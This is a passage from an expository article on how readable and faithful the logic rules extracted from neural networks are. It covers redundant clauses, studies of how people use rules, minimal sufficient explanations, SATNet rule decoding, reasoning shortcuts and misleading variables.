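| Cars, "very good" | NOT very high maintenance cost AND NOT two persons AND NOT low safety AND NOT medium safety | NOT very high maintenance cost AND NOT two persons AND high safety |
| Tic-tac-toe | X in the centre AND NOT O in the centre AND NOT X in the middle-left square | X in the centre AND NOT X in the middle-left square |

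In the top three rows, one clause makes the others redundant. If every car for two persons is unacceptable, then so is every car for two persons with low safety, so the longer clause adds nothing. In general, "A OR (A AND B)" is equivalent to "A". Phua removed duplicate clauses before printing the rules but kept clauses that a shorter one already covers.

The surplus clauses can mislead readers as well as slow them down. Two of the three clauses for unacceptable cars mention safety, so a reader might expect the rule to exempt two-person cars with high safety. It does not, and its short form would not suggest such an exemption.

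The simplifications in the last two rows require knowing how the data were coded. One-hot coding gives each possible value of an attribute its own yes-or-no variable, and exactly one of these variables is true. A car's safety is low, medium or high, so "NOT low AND NOT medium" means "high". A square that holds an X can't also hold an O, so the condition about O is redundant. A program that treats all the variables as unrelated will miss both simplifications, because they are valid only for records that obey the coding.

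Even in its short form, the tic-tac-toe rule looks odd because it requires that the middle-left square contain no X. The task is to tell whether X has won, and an extra X never breaks a winning line. The condition may still help on average, because an X that isn't in that square is somewhere else, perhaps in a corner, which lies on more lines. People can understand the rule, but anyone who knows the game would want a justification for it.

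For cars, a reader also has to combine four rules, one for each class. A car for four persons with a medium boot, low maintenance cost and high safety satisfies the rules for "acceptable", "good" and "very good". A car for four with low safety satisfies none of the four rules. Someone who understood every rule still could not predict the class of either car without knowing how the software handles cars that satisfy several rules or none.

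The empty rule for "recommend" in the nursery-school data, mentioned earlier, is the easiest to apply because the answer is always no. Only two of the 12,960 applications in the data set belong to that class. Phua produced these example rules from 5% of the data, and a random sample of that size has a 90% chance of containing neither application. The empty rule is a sensible response to a sample that contains neither, but it wouldn't help a parent understand why their child's application wasn't in the "recommend" class.

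Reading a rule can also expose a weakness in the data. Phua's spam rule requires that the words "hp", "hpl", "george" and "meeting" each appear no more often than in the median email. The legitimate emails in that data set came from researchers at Hewlett-Packard, one of whom was named George. A reader who knows this can see that the rule would work badly on other people's email, which an accuracy score on the same data would not show.

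### Two rules for diabetes

Phua's paper contains two different rules for diabetes. The main text gives

high glucose AND older age

while the appendix gives

high glucose AND high blood pressure AND high skinfold thickness AND older age

In both rules, "high" and "older" mean above the median. Every patient who satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one, but an older patient with high glucose and low blood pressure satisfies only the shorter one. If the conditions were independent, the shorter rule would flag one patient in four and the longer rule one in 16. The conditions are correlated, so the real difference is probably smaller.

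The same network can produce both rules because it derives a new rule from whatever examples it receives. For the main text, Phua describes using about 20% of the data and keeping every clause with a gate of at least 0.5. The rule in the appendix came from 5% of the data and an automatic procedure for selecting clauses. Since both settings changed, it is impossible to tell which change added blood pressure and skinfold thickness. The rule for breast cancer also gained a condition, about the thickness of cell clumps.

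A doctor might conclude that blood pressure doesn't matter to the model after seeing only the shorter rule, or that it is essential after seeing only the longer one. Phua describes the rules in the main text as clinically plausible but doesn't present them as validated medical rules. The longer rule sounds plausible too, so we can't use plausibility to decide which is right. It would be more informative to draw many samples, derive a rule from each under fixed settings, and report how often each condition appears. This would extend the classic criterion of consistency, which applies to the rules' answers, to their conditions.

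### How long the formulas get

Bizzaro and Daniele compared the length of formulas from Logic of Hypotheses with that of Concept Rule Sets, the rules extracted from the MLLP. They used the seven data sets with two classes and restricted both kinds of network to one layer of ANDs followed by a single OR, so that every formula was a DNF. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Data set | Clauses, Concept Rule Sets | Clauses, Logic of Hypotheses | Literals per clause, Concept Rule Sets | Literals per clause, Logic of Hypotheses |
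|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 118.8 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Magic04 (telescope data) | 73.7 | 30.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Adult | 10.8 | 17.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Banknote | 8.3 | 10.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 8.0 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Mushroom | 7.7 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Blogger | 6.6 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Concept Rule Sets were shorter than the formulas from Logic of Hypotheses on five of the seven data sets. On tic-tac-toe they averaged eight clauses of three literals, the same size as the correct rule. But on bank marketing they contained roughly 725 literals, about ten times as many as the formulas from Logic of Hypotheses, and on the telescope data they were more than twice as long. Neither method reliably produces shorter rules, although Logic of Hypotheses had no failure as extreme as the one on bank marketing.

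The length of a DNF matters more for explaining a "no" than a "yes". A reader can explain a "yes" with one true clause, which on bank marketing has about six conditions even in the longest formulas. To explain a "no", the reader has to find a false condition in every one of about 119 clauses. A bank customer who wasn't selected for an offer therefore needs a much longer explanation than one who was.

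These lengths apply to formulas that Bizzaro and Daniele had already shortened. They deleted clauses that a shorter clause made redundant, which never changes the formula's output. They also deleted clauses that were false for every training example. Such a clause may be true for a new input, in which case the shortened formula can return "no" where the network returns "yes". The rounding theorem guarantees that the formula agrees with the network only before this second deletion.

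### Testing readers on invented rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which features of a rule make it hard to use. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and told participants that a machine had learned them by studying aliens. The rules recommended food in one version and medicines in the other. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

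Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they received a description of an alien and worked out a recommendation that followed from the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation followed. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. Lage and colleagues recorded how long each answer took and whether it was correct, and participants rated on a five-point scale how easy the rules were to use.

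Three features of the rules varied, each in a separate experiment for food and for medicine:

- the number of lines and the length of each conclusion
- the number of newly defined concepts, and whether each had a name or was spelled out wherever it occurred
- the number of lines in which the same condition appeared.

New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, consistently across the tasks and across food and medicine. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier experiment that used only the verification task, includes an example of such a concept. An alien is "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing, and later lines use "windy" instead of repeating the two conditions. This shortens the text, but the reader has to learn and remember the new concept.

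The number of literals does not capture this difference. A deep gated network such as the four-layer MLLP builds units out of other units, so its printed rule either names the intermediate units or repeats their contents. Two rules with the same number of literals may differ greatly in how hard they are to use. An intermediate concept called "parent" is also probably more helpful than one called "unit 7". Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues (2016) in which intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes helped them to simulate a program faster.

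Other studies that Lage and colleagues review suggest that length does make rules harder to apply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) asked people to predict the output of models of house prices, and longer explanations made this harder. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied how accurate and how complete the explanations of a recommendation system were, and found that completeness was important for participants to understand correctly how the system worked. This finding is a reason not to cut a long rule down to its most common clauses, because readers may mistake the shortened rule for the whole model.

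### Longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied which rules people find plausible. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments of learned rules in four domains from 390 crowdsourced participants. The participants showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four domains they preferred longer ones.

This doesn't conflict with the finding that longer explanations are harder to simulate, since a rule can take more effort to apply and still sound better supported. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate their result to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more likely than "A" alone. The fallacy could easily lead a doctor to find the four-condition rule for diabetes more convincing than the two-condition rule because it mentions more risk factors. But an added condition can't increase the number of patients a clause covers, and it doesn't necessarily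 make the clause more precise.

Convincing explanations can also do harm, especially when the rule they present is unfaithful. According to Lage and colleagues, Bussone and colleagues (2015) found that overly detailed explanations from clinical decision-support software increased users' trust but led them to rely on it too much. Short or missing explanations prevented the over-reliance but lowered trust.

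The two students who rated rules from Neural-LP and DRUM for Sadeghian and colleagues were also judging plausibility, because their ratings depended on what they knew about families. They would have rated a rule poorly if it was false of families, even if it described the network accurately, and rated a correct rule well even if it had no effect on the network's predictions. The ratings are evidence that DRUM ranks sensible rules higher for two of the three relations tested, but they don't show that the rules explain the network.

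### Whether people learn from machine-made rules

A stricter test is whether the rule makes its readers better at the task. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces this idea to Donald Michie, who in 1988 distinguished three kinds of machine learner. A weak learner improves its own predictions by learning from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner expresses it in a form that measurably improves people's performance at the task. A network that prints an accurate rule is a strong learner, but only an experiment with people can show that it is ultra-strong.

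Muggleton and colleagues ran the first such experiments, using logic programs learned from examples. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, participants in Muggleton and colleagues' 2018 study read a program and then applied it to new problems. The researchers also measured how long people inspected the program, whether they could give it a meaningful name, and whether the name helped them apply it. Someone who recognises that a rule defines "grandparent" can use what they already know instead of the formula.

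*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research in which machine-learned rules measurably improved people's comprehension in simple classification tasks. In a later study, in which people learned a game, machine explanations helped in some cases and did harm in others. The paper's own experiments also varied the order of teaching. People understood more when concepts came in order of increasing complexity, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. People who also received machine-learned explanations adapted their strategies and performed better.

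*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) defines the effect of a machine's explanation as the difference in comprehension between people who learn with it and people who learn without it. The machine can count as ultra-strong only if this difference is positive and statistically significant. In earlier successes, readers often saw text and pictures rather than a bare formula, because experts had written templates to translate the learned programs. These templates taught people effectively, but experts had to write new ones for each new subject, and they didn't extend to more complicated programs. Having a language model write the explanations would remove this work, but in the study's human trial such explanations were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples to ask about.

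Apart from the two students' ratings, none of these experiments tested rules from gated networks. The results still count against assuming that a formula will be helpful, because rules written in plain logic have improved people's understanding in some tasks and damaged it in others. The designers of a medical system would therefore need to test their own rules on the doctors who would use them.

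### Editing a learned policy

A rule made of discrete conditions has practical advantages that don't depend on how well it teaches. For example, a person can edit it. Baugh and colleagues had an agent that had learned to turn right, open three doors and walk into the goal in the corridor with doors. They translated its network into a short logic program and then edited the program.

Baugh and colleagues then changed what the agent had to do to finish. In one version, it had to stop in front of the goal and use the "toggle" action, which normally opens doors. In the other, it had to stand on the goal and toggle there. An ordinary neural network trained on the original corridor couldn't finish either version within the step limit without retraining. Baugh and colleagues edited the logic program by hand into four short rules for each version, then loaded the edited programs back into their network.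 Without further training, the new agents finished both versions in the fewest possible steps.

This directly shows that someone can change a learned rule and get the intended behavior. But the people who changed the rule had designed both the method and the corridor, so it is weaker evidence that a doctor or an engineer could do the same. The rules also referred to conditions the network had learned on its own, such as "a₁" and "a₁₂". People had to work out which views of the corridor made each condition true before they could edit the program sensibly.

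Editing also requires a short program, and the method doesn't always produce one. In another corridor, the left and right controls were reversed on one square, and the whole program was two lines that told the agent to go left on that square and right everywhere else. A reader can predict this agent's every move, and would easily see what to change if the controls were reversed on a second square.

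For blackjack, by contrast, one extracted program has 37 rules that define intermediate conditions and 201 that give the probability of taking a card or stopping. Each of the 201 rules lists every one of the 37 conditions or its negation, for a total of more than 7,400 conditions. A player in this version of the game faces only a few hundred situations, so a table of what to do in each would be easier to read. A program for driving a taxi around a small grid is also hard to read. It receives the taxi's situation as one of 500 numbers, and one of its clauses lists more than a hundred numbers to exclude.

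Both programs are symbolic, and a computer could run either. But a person who wanted to correct one bad move in blackjack would have to find the relevant line among 201 and check that changing an intermediate condition didn't alter the other 200. The corridor programs are easy to edit because the tasks have short solutions and training found them.

### Checking rules that nobody would read

Software can also compare a discrete rule with a specification, even when the rule is too long for people to read. *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this for SATNet, a network that learns the constraints of a puzzle from solved examples. SATNet relaxes MaxSAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. Here, a clause consists of literals joined by OR. The learned weights form a matrix S with one row per clause and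 one column per variable. In principle, an entry of 1 means that the clause contains the variable, −1 that it contains the variable's negation, and 0 that it contains neither.

Training leaves fractions in SATNet's matrix S, so the obvious way to obtain rules is to round them. Li and colleagues tried this on 4×4 Sudoku, where SATNet solved 99.89% of the test puzzles. They rounded S at every possible cut-off and gave the resulting clauses to an exact solver, which solved none of the test puzzles at any cut-off. When they instead wrote the correct Sudoku rules into S, SATNet solved only 53.95% of the puzzles. The trained matrix evidently did not approximate the clauses it was supposed to represent.

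This is because SATNet uses S only through the products of its columns, which form a second matrix, C, with one number for each pair of variables. Li and colleagues therefore decoded C, interpreting each number as a reward or penalty for giving two variables the same value. For example, the clause "a OR b" corresponds to three such terms: a reward w if a is true, a reward w if b is true, and a penalty w if a and b are equal.

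| a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | w + w − w = w |
| true | false | w |
| false | true | w |
| false | false | −w |

Every combination that satisfies the clause scores 2w more than the one that doesn't. With enough extra variables, such terms can represent any propositional formula, and each term can be written as a few weighted clauses for an ordinary solver.

An exact solver using the decoded clauses solved every 4×4 test puzzle. Li and colleagues then checked all 85,632 puzzles that have a unique solution and no unnecessary clues, and found that the decoded formula always gave the same solution as the human-written rules. They similarly verified the rules for adding binary numbers, counting symbols and computing parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s).

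The decoded formula was more accurate than the network it came from. SATNet got about nine of the roughly 8,560 test puzzles wrong because it searches for the best solution only approximately, while the exact solver always finds it. The check shows that the rules are correct for Sudoku, but not that they are faithful to SATNet's answers. This distinction matters to anyone who plans to keep using the network, although in this case replacing it with the solver would be better.

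Li and colleagues also used the decoding to repair a network. In a variant of SATNet that learns C directly, they translated the rule that a cell can't contain more than one digit into numbers and added these to the learned weights. The network then solved all the 4×4 test puzzles, including the ones it had failed. This is another case of editing, but the person doing it had to know one of the rules of Sudoku and didn't need to understand the learned formula.

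Few people could understand that formula. A 4×4 puzzle has 64 variables, four for each cell. If C has no zeros, the decoding produces about three clauses for every pair of variables, or more than 6,000 even without the extra variables. A person can state the rules in one sentence: each digit appears once in every row, column and block. The check can establish that the formula and this sentence are equivalent on every puzzle of the relevant kind without anyone reading the clauses.

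Software cannot always check the rules either. For ordinary 9×9 Sudoku, SATNet solved 88.30% of the test puzzles, and the decoded formula had hundreds of thousands of clauses. After several hours, neither of the two solvers Li and colleagues used had proved the formula correct or found a counterexample. For each puzzle that SATNet had failed, the decoded formula gave the correct solution a higher score than SATNet's wrong one, which suggests that the errors came from the approximate search. It is still unknown whether the formula is right about all other 9×9 puzzles.

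## What a readable rule leaves unexplained

Suppose a clinic's software and its printed flu rule give the same answer for every patient, and every doctor can follow the rule. A doctor may still not know which facts about a patient determined the answer, or what the words in the rule refer to. The doctor also can't learn from the rule whether changing one of those facts would change the illness or only the prediction.

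### The facts that settle one answer

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue that even models considered interpretable need explanations for their individual predictions. They explain a prediction with a minimal sufficient reason, which they call an abductive explanation. This is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the prediction whatever the other facts are. The set is minimal because removing any fact from it would break the guarantee.

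The flu rule from the first section gives a small example:

(fever AND cough) OR (fever AND NOT vaccinated) → flu

For a vaccinated patient with a fever and a cough, the only minimal sufficient reason for "flu" is "fever and cough", which is also the only true clause. An unvaccinated patient with the same symptoms has two such reasons, one for each clause.

A "no", by contrast, requires every clause to fail. For a vaccinated visitor with no fever and no cough, "no fever" is a sufficient reason on its own, because both clauses require a fever. "No cough and vaccinated" is another, because the missing cough makes the first clause false and the vaccination makes the second false.

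Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also define an answer to "why not something else?". A contrastive explanation is a set of facts that could change the answer if they changed, again with none to spare. For the visitor there are two:

| Question about the visitor | Answers |
|---|---|
| Why "no flu"? | no fever; or no cough and vaccinated |
| What would have to be different for "flu"? | fever and cough; or fever and vaccination |

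Each set in the second row shares a fact with every set in the first, and this holds in general. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev explain that earlier research proved the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a fact with every sufficient reason, and vice versa.

The reason for a "no" can be much shorter than the rule. In the bank-marketing experiment, a reader had to find a false condition in each of about 119 clauses. That search is long, but the resulting reason may contain only a few facts, because one fact can make many clauses false. For example, the correct rule for "X has won" at tic-tac-toe has eight clauses, one for each line. If the three squares of one diagonal contain no X, all eight clauses are false, because every other line crosses that diagonal.

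A program can find a minimal sufficient reason by starting with all the facts and trying to drop each one in turn, keeping a fact only if the answer could change without it. For a "no" from a DNF whose conditions can vary independently, each check is quick, because the program only has to confirm that the remaining facts make at least one literal false in every clause. For a "yes", it must confirm that the rule stays true for every combination of values the dropped facts could take, and no known algorithm does this quickly for every rule.

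### Conditions the answer did not need

A true clause is always sufficient for a "yes" from a DNF, but it may not be minimal. Here is another way to write the flu rule:

(fever AND cough) OR (fever AND NOT cough AND NOT vaccinated) → flu

This rule gives the same answer as the original for all eight kinds of patient. An unvaccinated patient with a fever and no cough satisfies the second clause, which lists those three facts. The missing cough does not affect the answer, because with a cough the patient would satisfy the first clause instead. A doctor who took that second clause as the explanation would wrongly conclude that the missing cough counted towards the diagnosis.

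Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call such a condition globally redundant. Removing it makes the clause true for more patients, but other clauses already give those patients the same answer. A condition is locally redundant if the rest of its clause implies it. For example, Phua's tic-tac-toe rule requires an X in the centre and also no O there.

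Siala and colleagues prove that readers can find a minimal sufficient reason by eye if the rules contain no redundant conditions and no two rules with different answers can apply to the same input. The reason is then the clause that is true. If one of its conditions were unnecessary, deleting that condition would leave the rule set's answers unchanged, so the rules would contain a redundant condition, contradicting the first requirement.

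Even a rule without redundancy doesn't list every reason. Consider the rule

(fever AND cough) OR (NOT fever AND chills) → flu

and a patient with a fever, a cough and chills. "Cough and chills" is a minimal sufficient reason, because the patient would satisfy one clause with a fever and the other without it. But neither clause contains that pair.

Redundancy is common in practice, at least in decision trees, where each path from the top to an answer works as a rule. Siala and colleagues checked classification trees trained with the software library scikit-learn. All 175 trees for which the check finished contained globally redundant conditions, which on average made up about a third of all conditions. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved that for some functions, every decision tree has paths that are longer than the real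 reason by an arbitrarily large margin, so careless training isn't the only cause. The review *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes similar results for other supposedly interpretable models.

Among rule sets from another tool, Orange, only 13 of the 115 that finished the check had globally redundant conditions. But about half of the pairs of rules with different answers could apply to the same input. When two such rules both apply, satisfying one doesn't guarantee its answer, because the software may break the tie in favor of the other. The car that satisfied three of Phua's four rules is an example.

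Surplus conditions are easier to deal with. Izza and colleagues propose algorithms that remove them from a tree path in polynomial time and run in negligible time in practice. A clinic could therefore print the reason for each patient's result next to the general rule.

### When clauses vote

Some models have clauses that are easy to read but don't explain any answer on their own. One example is the Tsetlin machine, a rule learner introduced in 2018. Each clause is an AND of literals, as in a DNF, and small counters record whether each literal is in or out, so there are no fractional gates to round. But the machine combines its clauses by voting rather than with OR. In the standard design, half of the clauses vote for a class, half vote against it, and the total decides the answer.

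In an invented example, a machine has six clauses of one literal each. "Fever", "cough" and "chills" vote for flu, and "vaccinated", "runny nose" and "sneezing" vote against it. The machine predicts flu if the votes for outnumber the votes against. Suppose a vaccinated patient has a fever, a cough, chills and a runny nose but isn't sneezing. There are three votes for flu and two against, so the machine predicts flu.

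None of the three true clauses in favor is sufficient on its own. The minimal sufficient reason is "fever, cough, chills and no sneezing", because removing any of the three symptoms or adding sneezing would produce a tie. One of these four facts comes from a clause that is false for this patient and contributed no vote, so a reader who looked only at the true clauses would miss it.

The same machine predicts flu exactly when at least four of six literals hold. The six are the three signs in favor of flu and the negations of the three signs against it. Written as a DNF, this rule has 15 clauses of four literals each. If the machine had 100 one-literal clauses, 50 for flu and 50 against, at least 51 of 100 literals would have to hold, and the DNF would need about 10²⁹ clauses. So writing out the vote as a formula is not a general solution, although the reason for a single patient's prediction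 is never longer than the list of that patient's facts.

Other rule learners also combine clauses by adding or voting. Boomer, one of the tools that Siala and colleagues tested, builds accurate models by adding up many rules. In its models, 99% of the pairs of rules with different answers could both apply to the same input. Siala and colleagues point out that this overlap helps make such models accurate but also makes their predictions computationally hard to explain.

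### What "high glucose" refers to

A sufficient reason is written in the same symbols as the rule, so it is only as clear as they are. In Phua's experiments, "high glucose" means above the median of the data set. If the median is 117 at one clinic and 135 at another, a reading of 125 counts as high at the first clinic but not at the second, even though the printed rule is the same.

Recalculating the median for each new group of patients can also hide a rise in glucose that all of them share. If every patient's glucose rose by 20 units, the median would rise by 20 too, and the rule would flag the same people as before, whereas a rule with a fixed limit would flag more. Doctors therefore need to know what number the word stands for and whether it will stay the same.

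The median can also be an odd threshold. Phua's spam rule requires that "george" appear no more often than in the median email. Fewer than half of the emails in that data set contain the word, so the median is zero and the condition means "does not contain george".

Bizzaro and Daniele, following Wang and colleagues, instead used an algorithm to choose the limits that best separate the classes in the data. These limits depend on the labels as well as the measurements, so the same symbol could mean different things at two hospitals with identical glucose readings but different diagnoses.

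### Symbols learned from pictures

A limit such as 117 can at least be printed. When a network learns its symbols from images, someone has to find out after training what each symbol means, as Bizzaro and Daniele had to in their experiment with tic-tac-toe boards made of images.

Each square of the board was a picture of a handwritten digit, with 0 standing for X, 1 for O and 2 for a blank square. An image network turned each picture into three numbers between 0 and 1, and a rule learner used the 27 numbers from the nine squares as its conditions. The two parts trained together, and the only label was whether X had won, so nothing in the training data identified the digits or assigned a meaning to the three outputs.

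After training, Bizzaro and Daniele calculated each output's average value for pictures of each kind and named it accordingly:

| The average is above 0.5 for | Name |
|---|---|
| one kind of picture | that kind, such as "X" |
| two kinds | the negation of the third, such as "not O" |
| all three kinds | always true |
| none | always false |

They then put these names into the extracted rule and tested it on the ordinary tic-tac-toe data, which list the contents of each square. They tried two versions of most models, one that learned a DNF and one that learned a rule in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of groups whose literals are joined by OR. The scores are F1, averaged over 30 training runs.

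| Model | Whole model, on images | Extracted rule, on stated boards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.91 | – |
| Logic gate network | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| MLLP, DNF | 0.80 | – |
| MLLP, CNF | 0.94 | – |
| Concept Rule Sets, DNF | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Concept Rule Sets, CNF | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Logic of Hypotheses, DNF | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Logic of Hypotheses, CNF | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The logic gate networks did worst in the second test, scoring 0.37, slightly below the 0.39 that a model gets by always giving the most common answer. Bizzaro and Daniele conclude that these networks fail when discretized, but the second test does more than round the gates. It also replaces the image network's fractional outputs with true or false, and it relies on the names being right. Either change could have lowered the score. Running the rounded gates on the image network's own rounded outputs would help separate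 the causes, because that test needs no names.

The naming procedure worked well for Logic of Hypotheses and for the CNF version of Concept Rule Sets, but it could still have contributed to the poor results for the logic gate networks, because each model trained its own image network and some outputs may be easier to name than others. Averaging can also hide a poor match. For example, an output that is 1 for 55% of the pictures of X and 0 for everything else would be named "X", even though it misses 45% of the pictures of X.

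The scores of the other extracted rules went up, probably because the second test has no handwriting to misread. Rounding can't explain the increase for Logic of Hypotheses, because its rounding is exact. Its score of 0.99 is for the rule applied to correctly read inputs, and someone who used the whole system on images should expect 0.97.

### A rule about the wrong player

Bizzaro and Daniele print the best rule each method found. The best DNF from Logic of Hypotheses is the correct eight-clause rule. The best CNF from Concept Rule Sets scores 0.984, but it doesn't mention X. Its first eight groups require, for each line, at least one square without an O. Together they mean "O has no line", although the question is whether X has one.

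This works because the data contain only finished games. Of the 958 boards, X has won 626, O has won 316 and 16 are draws, so if O has no line, X has nearly always won. The rule's last two groups each exclude one draw, and the rule counts the other 14 as wins for X. Those 14 are its only errors, which gives exactly the published score.

Anyone who reads the rule can predict where it will fail. It usually classifies an unfinished board, where neither player has a line yet, as a win for X. The score of 0.984 doesn't reflect this error because the test data contain no such boards.

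The best CNF from Logic of Hypotheses has the opposite problem. It uses the right symbol and scores 0.999, but few readers would recognise it as a description of three in a row. It consists of about two dozen groups, such as "X is in square 1, 5 or 9" (numbered left to right, top to bottom). Every winning line includes at least one square from each group, so if one group is false, X can't have won. This makes the rule well suited to explaining a "no".

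### Right answers from wrong concepts

The symbols in the rule about O had the right names, but a model can also get the right answers through concepts that don't mean what their names suggest. This is called a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a clinic refers patients to a specialist if a photograph shows a rash or a swelling. An image network could report every rash as a swelling and every swelling as a rash, and every referral would still be correct and the printed rule, "rash OR swelling → refer", would be the same.

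Bizzaro and Daniele's wildfire experiment has a less obvious shortcut. Two of the nine conditions, "forest" and "dry vegetation", came from an image network, and the other seven came from a table. One of the three parts of the true rule concerns fuel:

fuel = forest OR (dry vegetation AND wind)

If the other two parts of the rule hold, the answers are as follows.

| Picture | Risk with wind | Risk without wind |
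|---|---|---|
| Forest, dry vegetation | yes | yes |
| Forest, no dry vegetation | yes | yes |
| Dry vegetation, no forest | yes | no |
| Neither | no | no |

The first two rows are identical, so the risk labels contain no information about whether a forest is dry. A network that output "dry vegetation" for every forest would still predict every risk label correctly. But that output would be useless to someone who later reused it, perhaps to decide which forests to clear first.

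When Bizzaro and Daniele fixed the correct rule and trained only the image network, the network learned to recognise both concepts with high accuracy. Training therefore mostly avoided the shortcut, probably because dry vegetation looks much the same with or without trees. The labels did not guarantee this result, and the accuracy of the risk predictions could not have confirmed it. Bizzaro and Daniele could check it because they had generated the pictures and knew what each showed. With real photographs, somebody would have to label a sample by hand.

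### Flipping a condition

Even when a rule is correct and its symbols are well understood, a doctor may misread its prediction as a statement about causes. Suppose a vaccinated patient has a fever and a cough, and the flu rule predicts flu. One contrastive explanation is the cough, because without it the rule would predict no flu. Cough medicine might therefore change the prediction, but the patient would still have flu.

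Phua tried to steer the Neural Rule Inducer toward causal conditions by adding a counterfactual loss to the training objective. One part, described earlier, discourages the network from depending on literals it has left out. Another part, the necessity loss, applies to the literals it has selected. For each positive example, the program flips those literals, recalculates the clauses, and adds a penalty if a clause that covered the example stays true. Phua reasons that a selected literal should be causal, so flipping it should make the clause false.

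But flipping a selected literal to false makes an AND clause false whether or not the literal is causal. In the gated formula, a false literal with gate z multiplies the clause's value by 1 − z, which is close to 0 if the gate is close to 1. Suppose flu patients tend to carry tissues and the network has learned the clause "fever AND carries tissues". Taking away the tissues makes the clause false, so the penalty is close to zero. The calculation doesn't measure whether the patient would still have flu, which is what matters for causation.

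The necessity loss therefore measures whether the clause depends on the literal. It pushes the selected gates towards 1, which makes the printed rule a better description of the network. But testing causation would require the correct label for the altered patient. In Phua's artificial training data, applying the generating rule to the flipped example would give that label, but the loss doesn't use it.

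The necessity loss had a small measured effect. Without it, average accuracy on real data fell from 74.8% to 74.1%, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 4.7 points. Phua also reports that the network selected more spurious literals without the loss, but does not say how many.

### Hiding the true rule behind distractors

Phua tested resistance to misleading variables by adding up to 32 distractors, which correlate with the label but aren't part of the rule that produced it. At the strongest setting, each distractor was true for 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every test, and with 32 distractors at the strongest setting it was 97.6%.

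The printed rules could have been highly accurate and still contained distractors, because distractors this strong predict the label well by themselves. The table gives the accuracy of rules made only of distractors, assuming the distractors are independent of each other within each class.

| Rule | Right on positives | Right on negatives |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| (d₁ AND d₂) OR (d₃ AND d₄) | 96.4% | 98.0% |
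| (d₁ AND d₂) OR (d₃ AND d₄) OR (d₅ AND d₆) | 99.3% | 97.0% |

A network could therefore reach about 97.6% without using any variable from the true rule. In Phua's separate test of label noise, the model was 92.3% accurate with clean labels. If the two tests used comparable problems, adding distractors raised accuracy, which would suggest that the network was using them.

Phua also cites an accuracy of 96.7% at the other end of the scale, where each distractor was true for 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. Phua attributes this accuracy to the model learning to ignore the noise, but these distractors are as informative as the others, because "NOT d₁" matches the label 90% of the time and the network receives every negation as a literal.

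Training gave the network little reason to avoid such variables. In the first half of each training problem's examples, the misleading variables were true for 30% of the positives and 70% of the negatives. In the second half, these rates were swapped. The program then shuffled the examples. Over the whole problem, each misleading variable was true for about half of each class, so on its own it was nearly useless for predicting the class. The network could learn to ignore variables like these without learning to reject one that is right 90% of the time.

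No learner could reliably tell a strong distractor from a variable in the true rule using the data alone, because the two can have the same statistics. That takes outside knowledge or an experiment. In an artificial test the experiment is easy, because once the network has produced a rule, a program can generate new examples in which the distractors are pure coin flips. On balanced classes, the two-pair rule in the table would then be right only half the time, while the true rule would still always be right. A simpler check is to count how many printed rules contain a distractor.

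### The same limits in other explanations

None of these problems is specific to rules. An explanation that assigns each feature a score also has to name the features, so "glucose above the median" would be just as ambiguous there. If a model relies on a distractor, an accurate score for that distractor will be high, and a reader could mistake the distractor for a cause. Siala and colleagues also tested Anchor, which explains single predictions of any model with a short rule, and found that its rules for different answers could apply to the same input, as Orange's could.

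A written rule also makes several of these faults easier to find. Searching a rule for a distractor takes seconds. The missing X in the tic-tac-toe rule is obvious to anyone who knows the game, and the rule's 14 errors can be worked out from its text. Similarly, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev recommend models such as decision trees despite their criticism, because software can in practice compute rigorous explanations for them efficiently.

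Reading a rule is less helpful when the network assigns its symbols incorrectly. The wildfire rule would look the same if the network labeled every forest as having dry vegetation. Someone would have to compare the network's outputs with pictures of forests to find the error.
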